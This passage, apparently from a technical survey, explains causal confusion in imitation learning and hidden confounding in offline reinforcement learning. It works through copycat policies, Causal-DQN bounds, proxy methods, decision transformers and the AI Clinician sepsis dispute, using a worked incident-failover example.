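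Driving simulations showed the same result without an artificial clue. In 2019, Dequan Wang and colleagues trained driving policies with and without a record of the car's recent path, using the realistic streets of the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The policy with the record predicted held-out driving better but drove worse. It covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though both collision counts varied widely. The recent path is useful information, but it also shows what the driver was just doing.

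### Searching for the expert's reasons

If an agent cannot tell from the records which inputs the expert relied on, it has to find out by acting or by asking the expert. The remedy in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* starts by dividing the observation into n separate factors. For images, a second network compresses each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, which serve as the factors. Each factor either influences the expert or does not, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. With 30 factors there are more than a billion graphs, too many to train a policy for each.

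The researchers therefore trained one network to stand in for all of them. A string G of n zeros and ones represents a graph, with a one for each factor that influences the expert. For each training example, the program draws G at random, blanks out every factor marked zero, and gives the network both the remaining factors and G itself:

π_G(x) = f([x ⊙ G, G])

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying item by item. After training, setting G to a particular string produces a policy that uses only the factors in the graph that string represents.

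The agent can then find the right G by trial. It runs π_G for one episode, records the total reward, and repeats this with other graphs. A linear regression of reward on G gives each factor a weight, and the agent then samples graphs with highly weighted factors more often. A factor like the brake light gets a low weight because policies that use it fail.

When trials are dangerous, the agent can ask the expert instead. It collects situations where the policies for different causal graphs disagree most, asks what the expert would do in them, and favors the graphs whose policies match the expert's answers. One question about a clear road with the brake light on could rule out many graphs.

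Search by trial recovered the correct factors in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. It also removed the harm done by the extra symbol in Pong and UpNDown, and reduced it in Enduro. Expert queries helped in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games. The method depends on a clean division into factors. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's inputs so that each number combined all of them, performance fell, especially with expert queries.

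A standard way to look for causes in the demonstrations is to test whether a factor still helps predict the expert's action once the previous situation and action are known. In MountainCar, one true cause shared 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, but only 0.019 bits after this adjustment. For the irrelevant factor, the figure fell from 0.654 to 0.027 bits. The test failed because the car's present position and speed follow exactly from its previous state and action, so even the true causes seemed to add almost nothing.

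*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs neither trials nor expert queries. It requires control only over how each demonstration begins. Later in a run, nearly all variables are correlated because they share a past. But if experimenters set the starting state at random, a display of an earlier action will be unrelated to that state.

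For each feature of the first observation, the algorithm checks whether any part of the starting state is statistically related to both that feature and the expert's next few actions. If none is, it hides the feature from the policy. Given enough demonstrations and several assumptions, including that irrelevant features do not mislead the expert, the algorithm will not hide anything the expert uses.

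In a pole-balancing task, Pfrommer and colleagues added a colored square that showed the last action, and the algorithm hid only that square. The algorithm also helped in a robot-arm task, but covering the misleading feature by hand worked better. It needs features that separate cleanly and an expert willing to start from randomly chosen states. Engineers could arrange this in a test copy of a service, but could hardly do so in the live service.

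### Copying the previous action

Two successive camera frames may reveal a policy's previous action, even without a brake light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. The driver brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. A policy that repeats the previous action will predict all but one of these actions correctly, but when it controls the car, it will keep braking after the light turns green.

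This is called the copycat problem, and it is expected when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can recover past actions from its input. Incident logs often meet both conditions, since an engineer watching a service usually keeps watching it.

To check whether cloned policies were repeating their earlier actions, the researchers trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six simulated robots, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. In Hopper, the prediction error was one-eighth as large for the clone. One two-legged robot fell because it kept its right knee straight instead of bending it, and some policies cloned from a running robot never started to move.

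The robots' sensors in these tests reported joint positions but not speeds, so the policy needed the history. Adding the previous observation improved the clone's reward in five of the six tasks, even though the policy used it badly.

Removing every trace of the previous action would also remove useful information, because the previous action and the correct current one have much in common. Wen and colleagues therefore trained the policy against an adversary, a second network trained to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features. The adversary also receives the correct current action, so training removes from those features only the information about the previous action that the two actions don't share.

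The clone's reward rose from 592 to 1,296 in the walking task, where the expert scored 2,428, and from 293 to 1,086 in Hopper, where the expert scored 1,780. The method requires no new trials or expert queries, but someone has to know in advance that the previous action is the misleading feature. It did not yet significantly improve results when the policy worked from images.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

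An expert's action can reveal something the expert knows but the log does not contain. If an experienced engineer rolls back a release, the release was probably faulty, even if nobody wrote down why. The same inference fails when the agent itself chose the rollback. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this mistaken inference in sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones, as language models do with text.

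In a simple example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on the expert's choices learns that whichever box is opened contains the prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts with certainty that it will win, although the true probability is one half.

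Let θ stand for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for the result. The model's belief about θ should depend on who acted:

Expert acted: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

Model acted: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert would choose a if θ were true. It belongs in the first formula because the expert knew θ, but the model makes its own choice without access to θ.

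This error can outweigh direct evidence. In a second example, a gambler faces five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. At first, the model gives every machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, machine 3 gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and each other machine gets 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability that machine 3 is the best then rises to 33%, despite the loss. If the model treats its choice as an intervention, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and the probability falls to 8%.

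Ortega and colleagues published three runs of 20 rounds for each model. The model that treated its own actions as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs. In one of these, it played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. The model that treated its actions as interventions tried more machines and ended up mostly playing the best one in all three runs.

A language model can make the same mistake in conversation. When it guesses at a fact, the guess stays in its context, where it looks like text from someone who knew. Retraining on the model's output reinforces the error, and an agent's saved notes can carry it into later runs. The problem is small when the context already contains the relevant facts, because the model has little left to infer from earlier actions.

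The 2021 analysis covers sequence models in general, and the error can arise when they learn only by predicting recorded behavior, whether text or other actions. Developers now also train language-model agents by reinforcement learning on the agents' own actions, and Ortega and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning does not treat an action as evidence about hidden facts. Finding out how much of the original error remains after such training requires tests of current models.

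### Experts who know more than the log contains

*Shaking the foundations* argues that more demonstrations do not remove the error, even if they include every possible sequence of events, because the hidden fact is missing from all of them. It proposes letting the learner act and then asking the expert what the right action would have been. The widely used algorithm DAgger does this repeatedly, adding the expert's answers to the training data each time.

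*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) tested how much feedback helps a learner trained to copy an expert. The learner had to choose among five options without ever seeing which was right, but it got a noisy signal after each choice. It often picked one option at random and repeated it for 2,000 steps, ignoring the signals, so it was right in only a fifth of runs. Engineers had already seen this behaviour, called "latching", in the steering (2006), braking (2017 and 2018) and acceleration (2019) of driving systems.

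Small changes in the error rates could switch the cloned learner from success to failure. A possible reason is that, in the slot machine example, choosing a machine multiplies its odds of being the best by six, while a loss only divides them by three. If the expert made more mistakes, each choice would raise the odds by less, and losses could outweigh it. In the experiments, cloning did succeed over a wider range of conditions when the expert was less reliable. The learner with feedback succeeded whenever the signals contained any information.

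Swamy and colleagues also proved that if a run gradually reveals the hidden fact and early mistakes are recoverable, a learner trained with feedback can eventually match the expert's average performance. Cloning has no such guarantee, because the clone chooses later actions from a history that includes its early errors. In a simulated running task where only the expert knew the target speed, giving the learner the last five steps of history made the clone worse but did not sharply reduce DAgger's performance.

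An expert may act on information that the learner never sees. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns, while the learner has only video. Whether imitation is possible then depends on the causal graph. An operations agent is in the same position if engineers act on phone calls from customers and the log contains only metrics.

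### Is it only distribution shift?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) attributes most of these failures to distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets in use, rather than to the policy learning the wrong cause. When a car trained to copy recorded driving brakes by mistake, it enters a situation in which it has just braked. Drivers in the recordings nearly always kept braking in that situation, so the car does too.

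In de Haan's experiments, the learner could see everything that influenced the expert. There was therefore no hidden confounder, and P(a | do(x)) equals P(a | x), where a is the expert's action and x is the whole situation. The brake light predicts braking when considered alone, but it adds nothing once the policy also takes the road into account. A sufficiently flexible network could learn this from enough recordings of every combination of light and road. One explanation is therefore that the policy fails because such recordings are scarce or the network is too limited.

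Distribution shift does more harm on longer tasks. If a policy errs in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters, it can make up to T²ε more mistakes than the expert over T steps, since one mistake may lead to unfamiliar situations and further mistakes. Expert feedback in those situations reduces this maximum to about Tε when mistakes are recoverable. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the maximum falls from 1,000 extra mistakes, or one at every step, to about one.

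Spencer and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty. If the learner can represent the expert's behavior exactly, more data is enough. If it cannot, but the expert sometimes visits every situation the learner will reach, a simulator can show which situations the learner reaches, and training can give more weight to the expert's records of them. If the expert never visits some of those situations, the learner has to ask the expert what to do in them.

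They found that plain cloning did well on seven standard benchmarks. It scored 500 out of 500 in a pole-balancing task and 3,258 in Hopper, against the expert's 3,554, though it was weaker and less consistent with a four-legged robot. When they repeated earlier experiments where cloning had failed, including de Haan's, cloning produced reasonable results with better training and different networks. They took this as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy, and did not take it as evidence that cloning was safe in the real world.

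De Haan's own results partly support them. In some tasks, policies given the previous action caught up with those that weren't when both were trained on more demonstrations. Including the previous action also made no significant difference to GAIL, a method that lets the learner act and rewards it for behavior that a second network cannot distinguish from the expert's. But GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes in Hopper, while the search over causal graphs needed tens.

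Feedback also fixed much of the copycat problem. In the walking task, DAgger scored 701 after 100 expert queries and 2,170 after 1,000, close to the expert's 2,428. But a simulated humanoid scored only 812 after 500,000 queries, compared with the expert's 4,963.

The two explanations are compatible when the learner can see everything the expert uses. The policy relies on a feature that does not cause the expert's action, and distribution shift makes that reliance harmful. The explanations differ more when the expert uses information the learner cannot see. Spencer and colleagues concede that a hidden confounder would cause poor performance even with unlimited data. Swamy's later work, which shares two authors with theirs, shows that feedback can still help if the hidden information gradually becomes apparent. Both remedies assume that the learner practices under the conditions it will meet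 in use.

### Hidden causes that change after training

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tests what happens when the learner lacks information the expert has. In one simulated task, a four-legged robot crosses a maze in the wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The wind also affects how hard it is to reach the goal. During training, the compass helps predict the expert's turns. When the wind changes, a policy that relies on the compass steers the robot into walls.

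The compass reading is a collider because both the robot's direction and the wind affect it. Using it as an input opens a path through the wind between the expert's action and the outcome. Causal imitation learning uses a causal graph to choose safe inputs before training. For each action, it looks for a set of observed variables that blocks every such path, much as the back-door criterion does for a single action. In this example, the set includes the robot's position, joint angles and speeds, but not the compass reading.

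Earlier versions of this method suited only short, simple tasks, because the set of safe inputs grew with every step. Tagor and colleagues assumed that causes act within a few steps and in the same way throughout, so the policy needs only the most recent inputs. They combined this with learning methods that train the policy in the simulator. The table shows how often each policy reached the goal after conditions changed. In the humanoid tasks, ground tremors replace the wind and a vibration sensor replaces the compass.

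| Task | Expert | Cloning, all inputs | Cloning, causal inputs | Best causal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 87.6% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 90.7% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 55.9% | 0.0% | 39.8% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

Three other methods without causal inputs also failed, although they had trained in the simulator. They trained in the same wind as the expert and scored about as well there as their causal counterparts, so a test under training conditions would not have exposed the problem. The causal policies also received a few past steps that the others did not, but this is unlikely to explain the failure, since the gap appeared only when conditions changed.

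The evidence is strong for the four-legged robot but weak for the humanoid in the large maze, where even the expert rarely succeeded and the differences could be due to chance. The researchers also designed the misleading sensors themselves and gave the learner the correct causal graph, whereas in a real system someone would have to know that the wind disturbs the compass. The researchers did not test DAgger, so the results do not show whether an expert's advice in the new wind would have helped.

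Some hidden causes are unknown to the expert as well. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) covers both these and the hidden causes that the expert can see. It treats Swamy's setting, in which the expert sees everything relevant, as a special case. In operations, an engineer may know about a planned sale that the log omits, while a failing network cable may affect the service without anyone knowing. Hidden causes also distort the rewards in a log, so they affect agents that learn from outcomes instead of copying actions.

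### Shortcuts in robots that follow instructions

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train them on large collections of demonstrations from many laboratories. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) explains that these collections can still contain accidental correlations because they consist of separate parts, each with little variety and little in common with the rest. If one laboratory recorded only cup-stacking and another only drawer-opening, the background is enough to identify the task, and the policy may not learn to use the instruction.

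*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) states the ideal as an equation. Let u be the feature that should determine the action, such as an object's shape and position, and v a feature that merely accompanies it, such as the background. A policy without shortcuts satisfies

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

so changing the background has no effect on what it does. A shortcut can develop even when u predicts the right action better than v, because v may be easier to learn.

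In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. It had learned from equal numbers of demonstrations of each movement, but most of the horizontal ones had a white background. In front of a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally when it should not have, and the book on top fell. It succeeded in 44% of trials.

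The researchers then used a method called Cupid to find the demonstrations most responsible for the failures, which were horizontal pulls in front of white. Rebalancing the training data raised the success rate to 84%. The imbalance was in how often each movement occurred with each background. Counting the two movements alone would not have revealed it, since they were already equally common.

Covering the misleading input, as with the dashboard, takes less work than collecting or rebalancing data. But *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) points out that an input that misleads in one task may be necessary in another. AC-VLA, a more selective method, removes the robot's wrist-camera view only while the gripper is closed.

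## Why does learning from logged rewards go wrong?

Offline reinforcement learning uses the results of past actions as well as the actions themselves, whereas an agent that only copies experts never learns whether their actions worked. The agent learns from a fixed log. Each record holds a situation s, the action a that someone took, a reward r that scores the result, and the next situation. From these records the agent estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s, then chooses the action with the highest estimate. The agent tries no new actions while it learns, so the method appeals to hospitals and other places where experiments are expensive or dangerous.

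An agent trained on logged rewards could outperform the people who produced the log by choosing whichever of their actions worked best. But standard methods depend on the log containing everything that influenced both the action and the result. If something is missing, Q(s, a), the estimated value of taking action a in state s, reflects the cases in which people took that action, and these may differ from the cases in which the agent will take it.

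### One decision with a hidden cause

In a contextual bandit, the simplest version of the problem, the agent sees a situation, takes one action and gets one reward. The bandit is confounded if a hidden variable u influenced both the logged action and the reward:

a = f_A(s, u)

r = f_R(s, a, u)

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the average reward in the log and the average when the agent sets the action itself as

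Seeing: E[R | s, a] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s, a)

Doing: E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s)

Only the weights differ, and back-door adjustment cannot correct them without a record of u.

If the failover log does not record severity, the learner estimates a recovery rate of 59% with failover and 78% when the service is left alone, so it never fails over. Failover would have raised the recovery rate by 12.5 points.

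### What the log can and cannot rule out

Without any assumption about severity, the log still limits what failover could achieve. Operators failed over in 500 of the 1,000 incidents, and 295 of those recovered. Nobody knows how many of the other 500 would have recovered with failover. If q is the unknown share, then

P(recovery | do(failover)) = 0.295 + 0.5q

Since q lies between 0 and 1, the recovery rate with failover lies between 29.5% and 79.5%. Without failover, 390 incidents recovered, so the same reasoning gives a recovery rate of 0.39 + 0.5q′, which lies between 39% and 89%. The two ranges overlap, so this log is not enough to determine whether failover improves recovery, however many incidents it includes.

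No other log with two actions and a yes-or-no outcome could show which action is better either. The lower bound on one action's success rate is at most the share of cases in which operators took that action. The upper bound for the other action is at least that share, because all of those cases might have succeeded under the other action. The two ranges must therefore meet.

An engineer can narrow the bounds if they are confident that the operators failed over in the harder incidents, meaning those less likely to recover under either action. In the log, 59% of the incidents with failover recovered. The incidents left alone would then be easier, so at least 59% of them would have recovered with failover, and q is at least 0.59. By the same reasoning, at most 78% of the incidents with failover would have recovered if left alone, so q′ is at most 0.78.

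| Policy | Raw figure | True rate | Range with no assumption | Range if operators failed over in harder incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fail over | 59% | 72.5% | 29.5% to 79.5% | 59% to 79.5% |
| Never fail over | 78% | 60% | 39% to 89% | 39% to 78% |

Under this assumption about the operators, the raw figure for failover is the lowest its true value could be, and the raw figure for leaving the service alone is the highest its true value could be. A learner that compares these figures compares the worst case for failover with the best case for leaving the service alone. The ranges of possible true values still overlap, so even if the assumption is correct, it does not prove that failover is better.

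### How the error spreads over several steps

Most operational tasks involve a series of decisions. Reinforcement learning handles them with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action in terms of the value of the situation it leads to:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max_a′ Q(S′, a′) | s, a]

S′ is the next situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In a confounded Markov decision process, the sequential version of the bandit, the hidden variable can influence the next situation as well as the action and the reward. A learner that relies on the log then misjudges both the situation an action leads to and the reward it earns.

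The equation also carries errors back to earlier decisions. Suppose the learner must first decide whether to handle an incident itself or pass it to an engineer, and engineers restore service in 70% of the incidents they receive. The learner expects to restore service in 78% of incidents it handles itself, because it wrongly assigned that rate to leaving the service alone. It therefore keeps every incident and restores service in 60% of them. Its estimate for the engineers was accurate, but it made the wrong first choice because it overestimated how well leaving the service alone would work.

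### Why pessimism about rare actions is not enough

Developers already have a standard defense against a different weakness of offline learning. If the log contains only three examples of an action and all three went well, its estimated value may be far too high, and a learner that looks for the highest value will find it. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimates for actions that are rare in the log. Besides the usual prediction error, it minimizes a penalty:

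log Σ_ã exp Q(s, ã) − Q(s, a)

The first term grows when any action ã has a high value, and the second term offsets this for the logged action a. High values therefore remain mainly where the logged data supports them.

Both actions are well represented in the failover log, with 500 incidents each. The 95% margins of error are about four points around 59% and 78%. Because the operators used the two actions equally often, the penalty can narrow the gap between their values but cannot reverse it. With 100 times as much data, the margins would shrink to less than half a point, but the figures would be just as misleading.

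In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) describe hidden confounding as "orthogonal" to the coverage of actions. They tested this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by hiding the angle of its thigh joint from the learner but not from the agent that produced the log. A learner that practiced without this sensor scored less than half as much as one with every sensor. Guiding the learner with values that conservative Q-learning had estimated from the log did not solve the problem.

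Pessimism is still useful once another method has dealt with the hidden cause. Liao and colleagues first work out which causal quantities the data can identify, then apply pessimism by choosing the policy with the best worst case given the remaining sampling error.

### Planning for the worst hidden cause

The bounds on the failover log suggest a more direct remedy, which is to apply pessimism to the hidden cause itself. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put such bounds inside the Bellman equation. Their method, Causal-DQN, adapts the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q from images. It computes a lower bound on the value of each action:

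Q_low(s, a) = P(a | s) × [r̃(s, a) + γ × expected value of the next situation] + P(not a | s) × [r_min + γ × value of the worst next situation]

P(a | s) is the share of logged cases in situation s that received action a, r̃(s, a) is their average reward, and r_min is the lowest possible reward. The first part uses the logged results of action a. The second assumes that action a would have earned r_min wherever the demonstrator, the agent that produced the log, chose something else.

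For a single decision with rewards of 0 and 1, this gives the same lower bounds as before: 0.5 × 0.59 = 29.5% for failover and 0.5 × 0.78 = 39% for leaving the service alone. A learner that picks the action with the higher lower bound will still never fail over. Its estimate is safe, since the true rate of 60% is above the 39% lower bound, but its choice is wrong. If the engineer knows that operators failed over in harder incidents and adds this as an assumption, the lower bound for failover rises to 59% while the other stays at 39%, and the same rule picks failover.

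Li and colleagues tested Causal-DQN on 12 Atari games. An expert program played with the full screen, while the learner saw the same screen with some areas masked. In Pong, the mask hid the opponent. The expert tended to hit the ball toward the center only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so center shots looked better to the learner than they were.

On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 and beat the expert in seven of the games. An ordinary DQN trained on the same masked demonstrations averaged 0.10, and one that learned by playing the masked games itself averaged 0.13. In Pong, Causal-DQN scored 21.0 and the ordinary DQN scored −20.8.

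These differences are large, but the games suited the method in several ways. The researchers looked for areas that the expert watched but a player could do without, whereas an outage may be impossible to handle without knowing its severity. The expert was very good and kept supplying new examples throughout training. The lower bound favors actions the expert takes often, which helps when the expert is usually right. All the learners trained for one million steps, too few for the DQN that practiced for itself, which began to improve only after about three million. The guarantee also assumes that the hidden influences are drawn afresh at each step, but an opponent's position carries over from one frame to the next.

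Juliani and colleagues use the log more cautiously, to compute an upper bound on the value of each situation. While the agent practices in the environment, they give it extra reward for moving toward situations with high bounds. They add this reward in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged, though a poor bound can slow learning. On simulated robots with hidden sensors, the method outperformed both practice without guidance and guidance from conservative Q-learning. But it requires practice in the environment, which offline learning was meant to avoid.

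### Proxies, rival models and other sites

Bounds accept that the hidden cause is unknown. Proximal methods try to reconstruct its influence from proxies, which are recorded variables that depend on it. Suppose the failover log omits severity but records whether each incident set off many alerts, and engineers know that 90% of severe incidents do so and 20% of minor ones. Of the 500 incidents with failover, 380 had many alerts. If x of them were severe, then

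0.9x + 0.2(500 − x) = 380

so x is 400, the correct number. Of the 295 that recovered, 199 had many alerts, and the same calculation shows that 200 of them were severe. Severe incidents with failover therefore recovered 200 times out of 400, or 50% of the time. Repeating this for the other incidents rebuilds the whole table from a log that never mentions severity.

The calculation divides by 0.7, the difference between the two alert rates. If alerts were equally common in severe and minor incidents, it would divide by zero, and if the rates were close, small errors in the counts would become large errors in the answer. With more hidden conditions, the rates form a matrix, which must be invertible. The alert rates must also depend only on severity, not on what the operators did or whether the service recovered. Proximal methods use a second proxy instead of alert rates known in advance, but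 they need similar assumptions.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) applies this idea to sequences of decisions, using proxies to correct the expected reward and combining it with a model of how situations change. That model still averages over the hidden conditions in which the experts took each action, so the correction covers rewards more fully than transitions. In the survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues, a proxy-based algorithm called PACE earned 65% more reward under confounding, in simulated environments that the researchers had built for the purpose.

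When no good proxy exists, a learner can still measure how much its conclusions depend on the missing information. Delphic offline reinforcement learning trains several models of the environment, each with a different hidden cause but all consistent with the log. For the failover log, a model that includes hidden severity might show that failover helps by 12.5 points, while one in which operators chose at random might show that it hurts by 19. The learner lowers its estimate of a policy's value in proportion to how much the models' estimates differ. Unlike sampling error, these differences will not go away with more data from the same log. The method doesn't need to identify the hidden cause, but at least one of the models must be close to the truth.

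Another company site may have recorded what the first one left out. Suppose site A recorded severity and has the original failover table, while site B knows only that 80% of its incidents are minor. If failover works equally well at both sites for incidents of the same severity, site B can reuse site A's rates with its own weights:

With failover: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 86%

Without failover: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 78%

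Pooling the two logs would mix site B's minor incidents with site A's severe ones. Liao and colleagues (October 2026) develop a general version for cases where no single site has enough information. They use graphs that mark which mechanisms may differ between sites, along with proxies and instrumental variables, which affect the outcome only by influencing which action is chosen. An on-call rota might be an instrumental variable if engineers are assigned at random and some fail over more readily than others. Liao and colleagues proved that, for the simplest policies, the loss from limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records, so four times as much data halves it. The proof requires the assumptions about the sites to be correct.

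The numerical experiments support the method, but like the Atari and Hopper experiments, they cannot show that real sites meet those assumptions. When researchers hide a known variable, they can compare a method's result with the right answer. In a live service, nobody knows which variables are missing, so nobody can tell from the log alone whether the alerts are an adequate proxy or whether failover works the same way at both sites.

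### Mistaking luck for skill

Some offline learners do not estimate values at all. A decision transformer learns to predict the logged action from the situation and the total reward that followed, called the return. To use it, an operator asks for a high return, and the model produces the actions that preceded high returns in the log. By Bayes' rule, it learns

P(a | s, return) ∝ P(return | s, a) P(a | s)

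This works well when the same action always has the same result. When results are partly random, the model can mistake luck for skill.

Suppose a failing service has two possible remedies, and operators chose between them by coin toss. A gradual restart always restores it after 20 minutes, giving 40 minutes of service in the next hour. An emergency patch works immediately 10% of the time, giving 60 minutes, and otherwise leaves the service down for the whole hour. Every logged run with 60 minutes of service used the patch, so a model trained on these logs and asked for 60 minutes will always apply the patch and will average six minutes. A learner that estimated the average service from each remedy would choose the restart.

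The coin toss rules out any confounder, but the return is a collider because it depends on both the action and chance. Selecting runs with a high return therefore makes the patch correlate with good luck, which an agent cannot choose. More data will not help, since every run with 60 minutes of service will still involve the patch. One remedy is to label each run with the average return of comparable runs instead of its own. The patch runs would then have a label of six, and an agent asked for a high return would choose the restart.

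Conditioning a model on success does not remove confounding either. In the failover log, 295 of the 685 recoveries followed a failover. A model conditioned on recovery but not given severity would therefore choose failover 43% of the time and recover about 65% of incidents, slightly fewer than the operators did.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known offline learner trained on real records is the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis. Sepsis can cause dangerously low blood pressure, which doctors treat with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow blood vessels), but they disagree about how much of each to give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the system's choices had a higher estimated value than doctors' choices. In a separate group of patients, mortality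 was lowest where the doctors' doses had matched the system's recommendations.

The system learned from data on 17,083 intensive care patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. It divided each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned the patient in each block to one of 750 states. It had 25 possible actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

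In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs scored better than the doctors in most of the original AI Clinician paper's 500 repetitions. They argued that the sickest patients often die despite good treatment, so a learner can associate treatment with death and avoid it.

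The scores came from weighted importance sampling, which estimates a new policy's value by reweighting past cases. Each patient is weighted by how likely the new policy was, relative to the doctors, to choose the treatments that patient received. The policy of giving no drugs was therefore scored only on untreated patients. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that these were the healthiest patients, so the score could not be compared with those of other policies. They added that the AI Clinician did not avoid treatment, since on average it recommended higher vasopressor doses than the doctors gave.

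The reply answers the charge of general undertreatment, but its explanation of the no-drug score casts doubt on the evaluation. If the failover log omits severity, the same reweighting scores a policy of never failing over at 78%. If the log includes severity, the few severe incidents that operators left alone get more weight, and the estimate falls to the correct 60%. Reweighting should likewise have corrected for the better health of untreated patients. If it did not, either the 750 states failed to capture how ill patients were, or the data included too few very ill patients who went untreated. Either problem could also distort the AI Clinician's own score.

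Komorowski and colleagues also reported that when their model simulated the doctors' policy, it predicted mortality of 22.47%, compared with an actual 22.5%. This shows that the model reproduced what happened under that policy. But the evaluation was meant to estimate what would happen under a different policy, and a confounded model could match the actual mortality rate equally well and still get that wrong.

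The critics' evidence also has limits. Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system using one-hour blocks and data from 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They presented one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended level for hours while their version advised no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model and a single chosen case. They noted that the patient's doctors had also tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours, probably for reasons not recorded in the data. If so, the case illustrates the critics' broader concern, because the data would include the doctors' decision and its outcome but not the reason for it.

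*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarizes Jeter's argument that common treatments for very ill patients have consistently low rewards, while rarer ones can have high but noisy values. A system trained on these rewards may therefore recommend a rare treatment because of noise. Pessimistic value estimates can reduce that risk, and the AI Clinician excluded very rare actions. In more than two-thirds of the states, doctors had chosen its recommended action more than 5% of the time. But excluding rare actions does not correct the low values of common ones.

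### End-of-life care and severity in later studies

One plausible hidden reason is a decision to stop life-prolonging treatment and keep a dying patient comfortable. Guidelines recommend adjusting treatment to a patient's lactate, which rises in severe illness. But when doctors move a patient to comfort care, they reduce vasopressors, often while lactate is high. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) used records that had no label for such decisions.

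Researchers compared a decision transformer with a model that did not see earlier treatments and learned partly by conservative Q-learning. The transformer matched the doctors' doses more closely, with a mean squared error of 0.0098 against 0.0742. It also scored slightly better on fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from the log (65.3 against 63.4). The researchers then raised only the lactate values in the patients' records. The transformer reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels, while the other model steadily increased it, by about 10% in all.

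The test revealed a dangerous response that both standard scores had missed. The evidence that comfort care caused it is indirect, because nobody could identify the patients involved. The two models also differed in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered. Because the transformer took earlier doses as input, raising lactate without changing those doses may have produced combinations of lactate and doses that rarely occur in real patients.

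Severity can distort a value estimate even when it is recorded. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used conservative Q-learning to choose drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using data on 44,894 patients from a Korean registry. The reward combined disability after three months with a penalty for early deterioration. The learned policy seemed to beat the doctors by 0.0101 on the reward scale (p = 0.0002). Rhee then corrected the reward by subtracting the outcome and deterioration that another model predicted from each patient's condition before treatment. The gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). When the outcome was disability after one year, a similar correction reduced the gain from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

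Rhee attributes the original gain to the reward containing severity. But subtracting a prediction made before treatment lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so with exact estimates the gain would not have changed. More likely, the value estimates adjusted poorly for severity, or the gain was partly noise. The first p-value came from 15 overlapping splits of the same patients, so the gain looked more certain than it was. Even when a confounder is recorded, learning can go wrong if the learner adjusts for it badly.

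### Where the AI Clinician stands now

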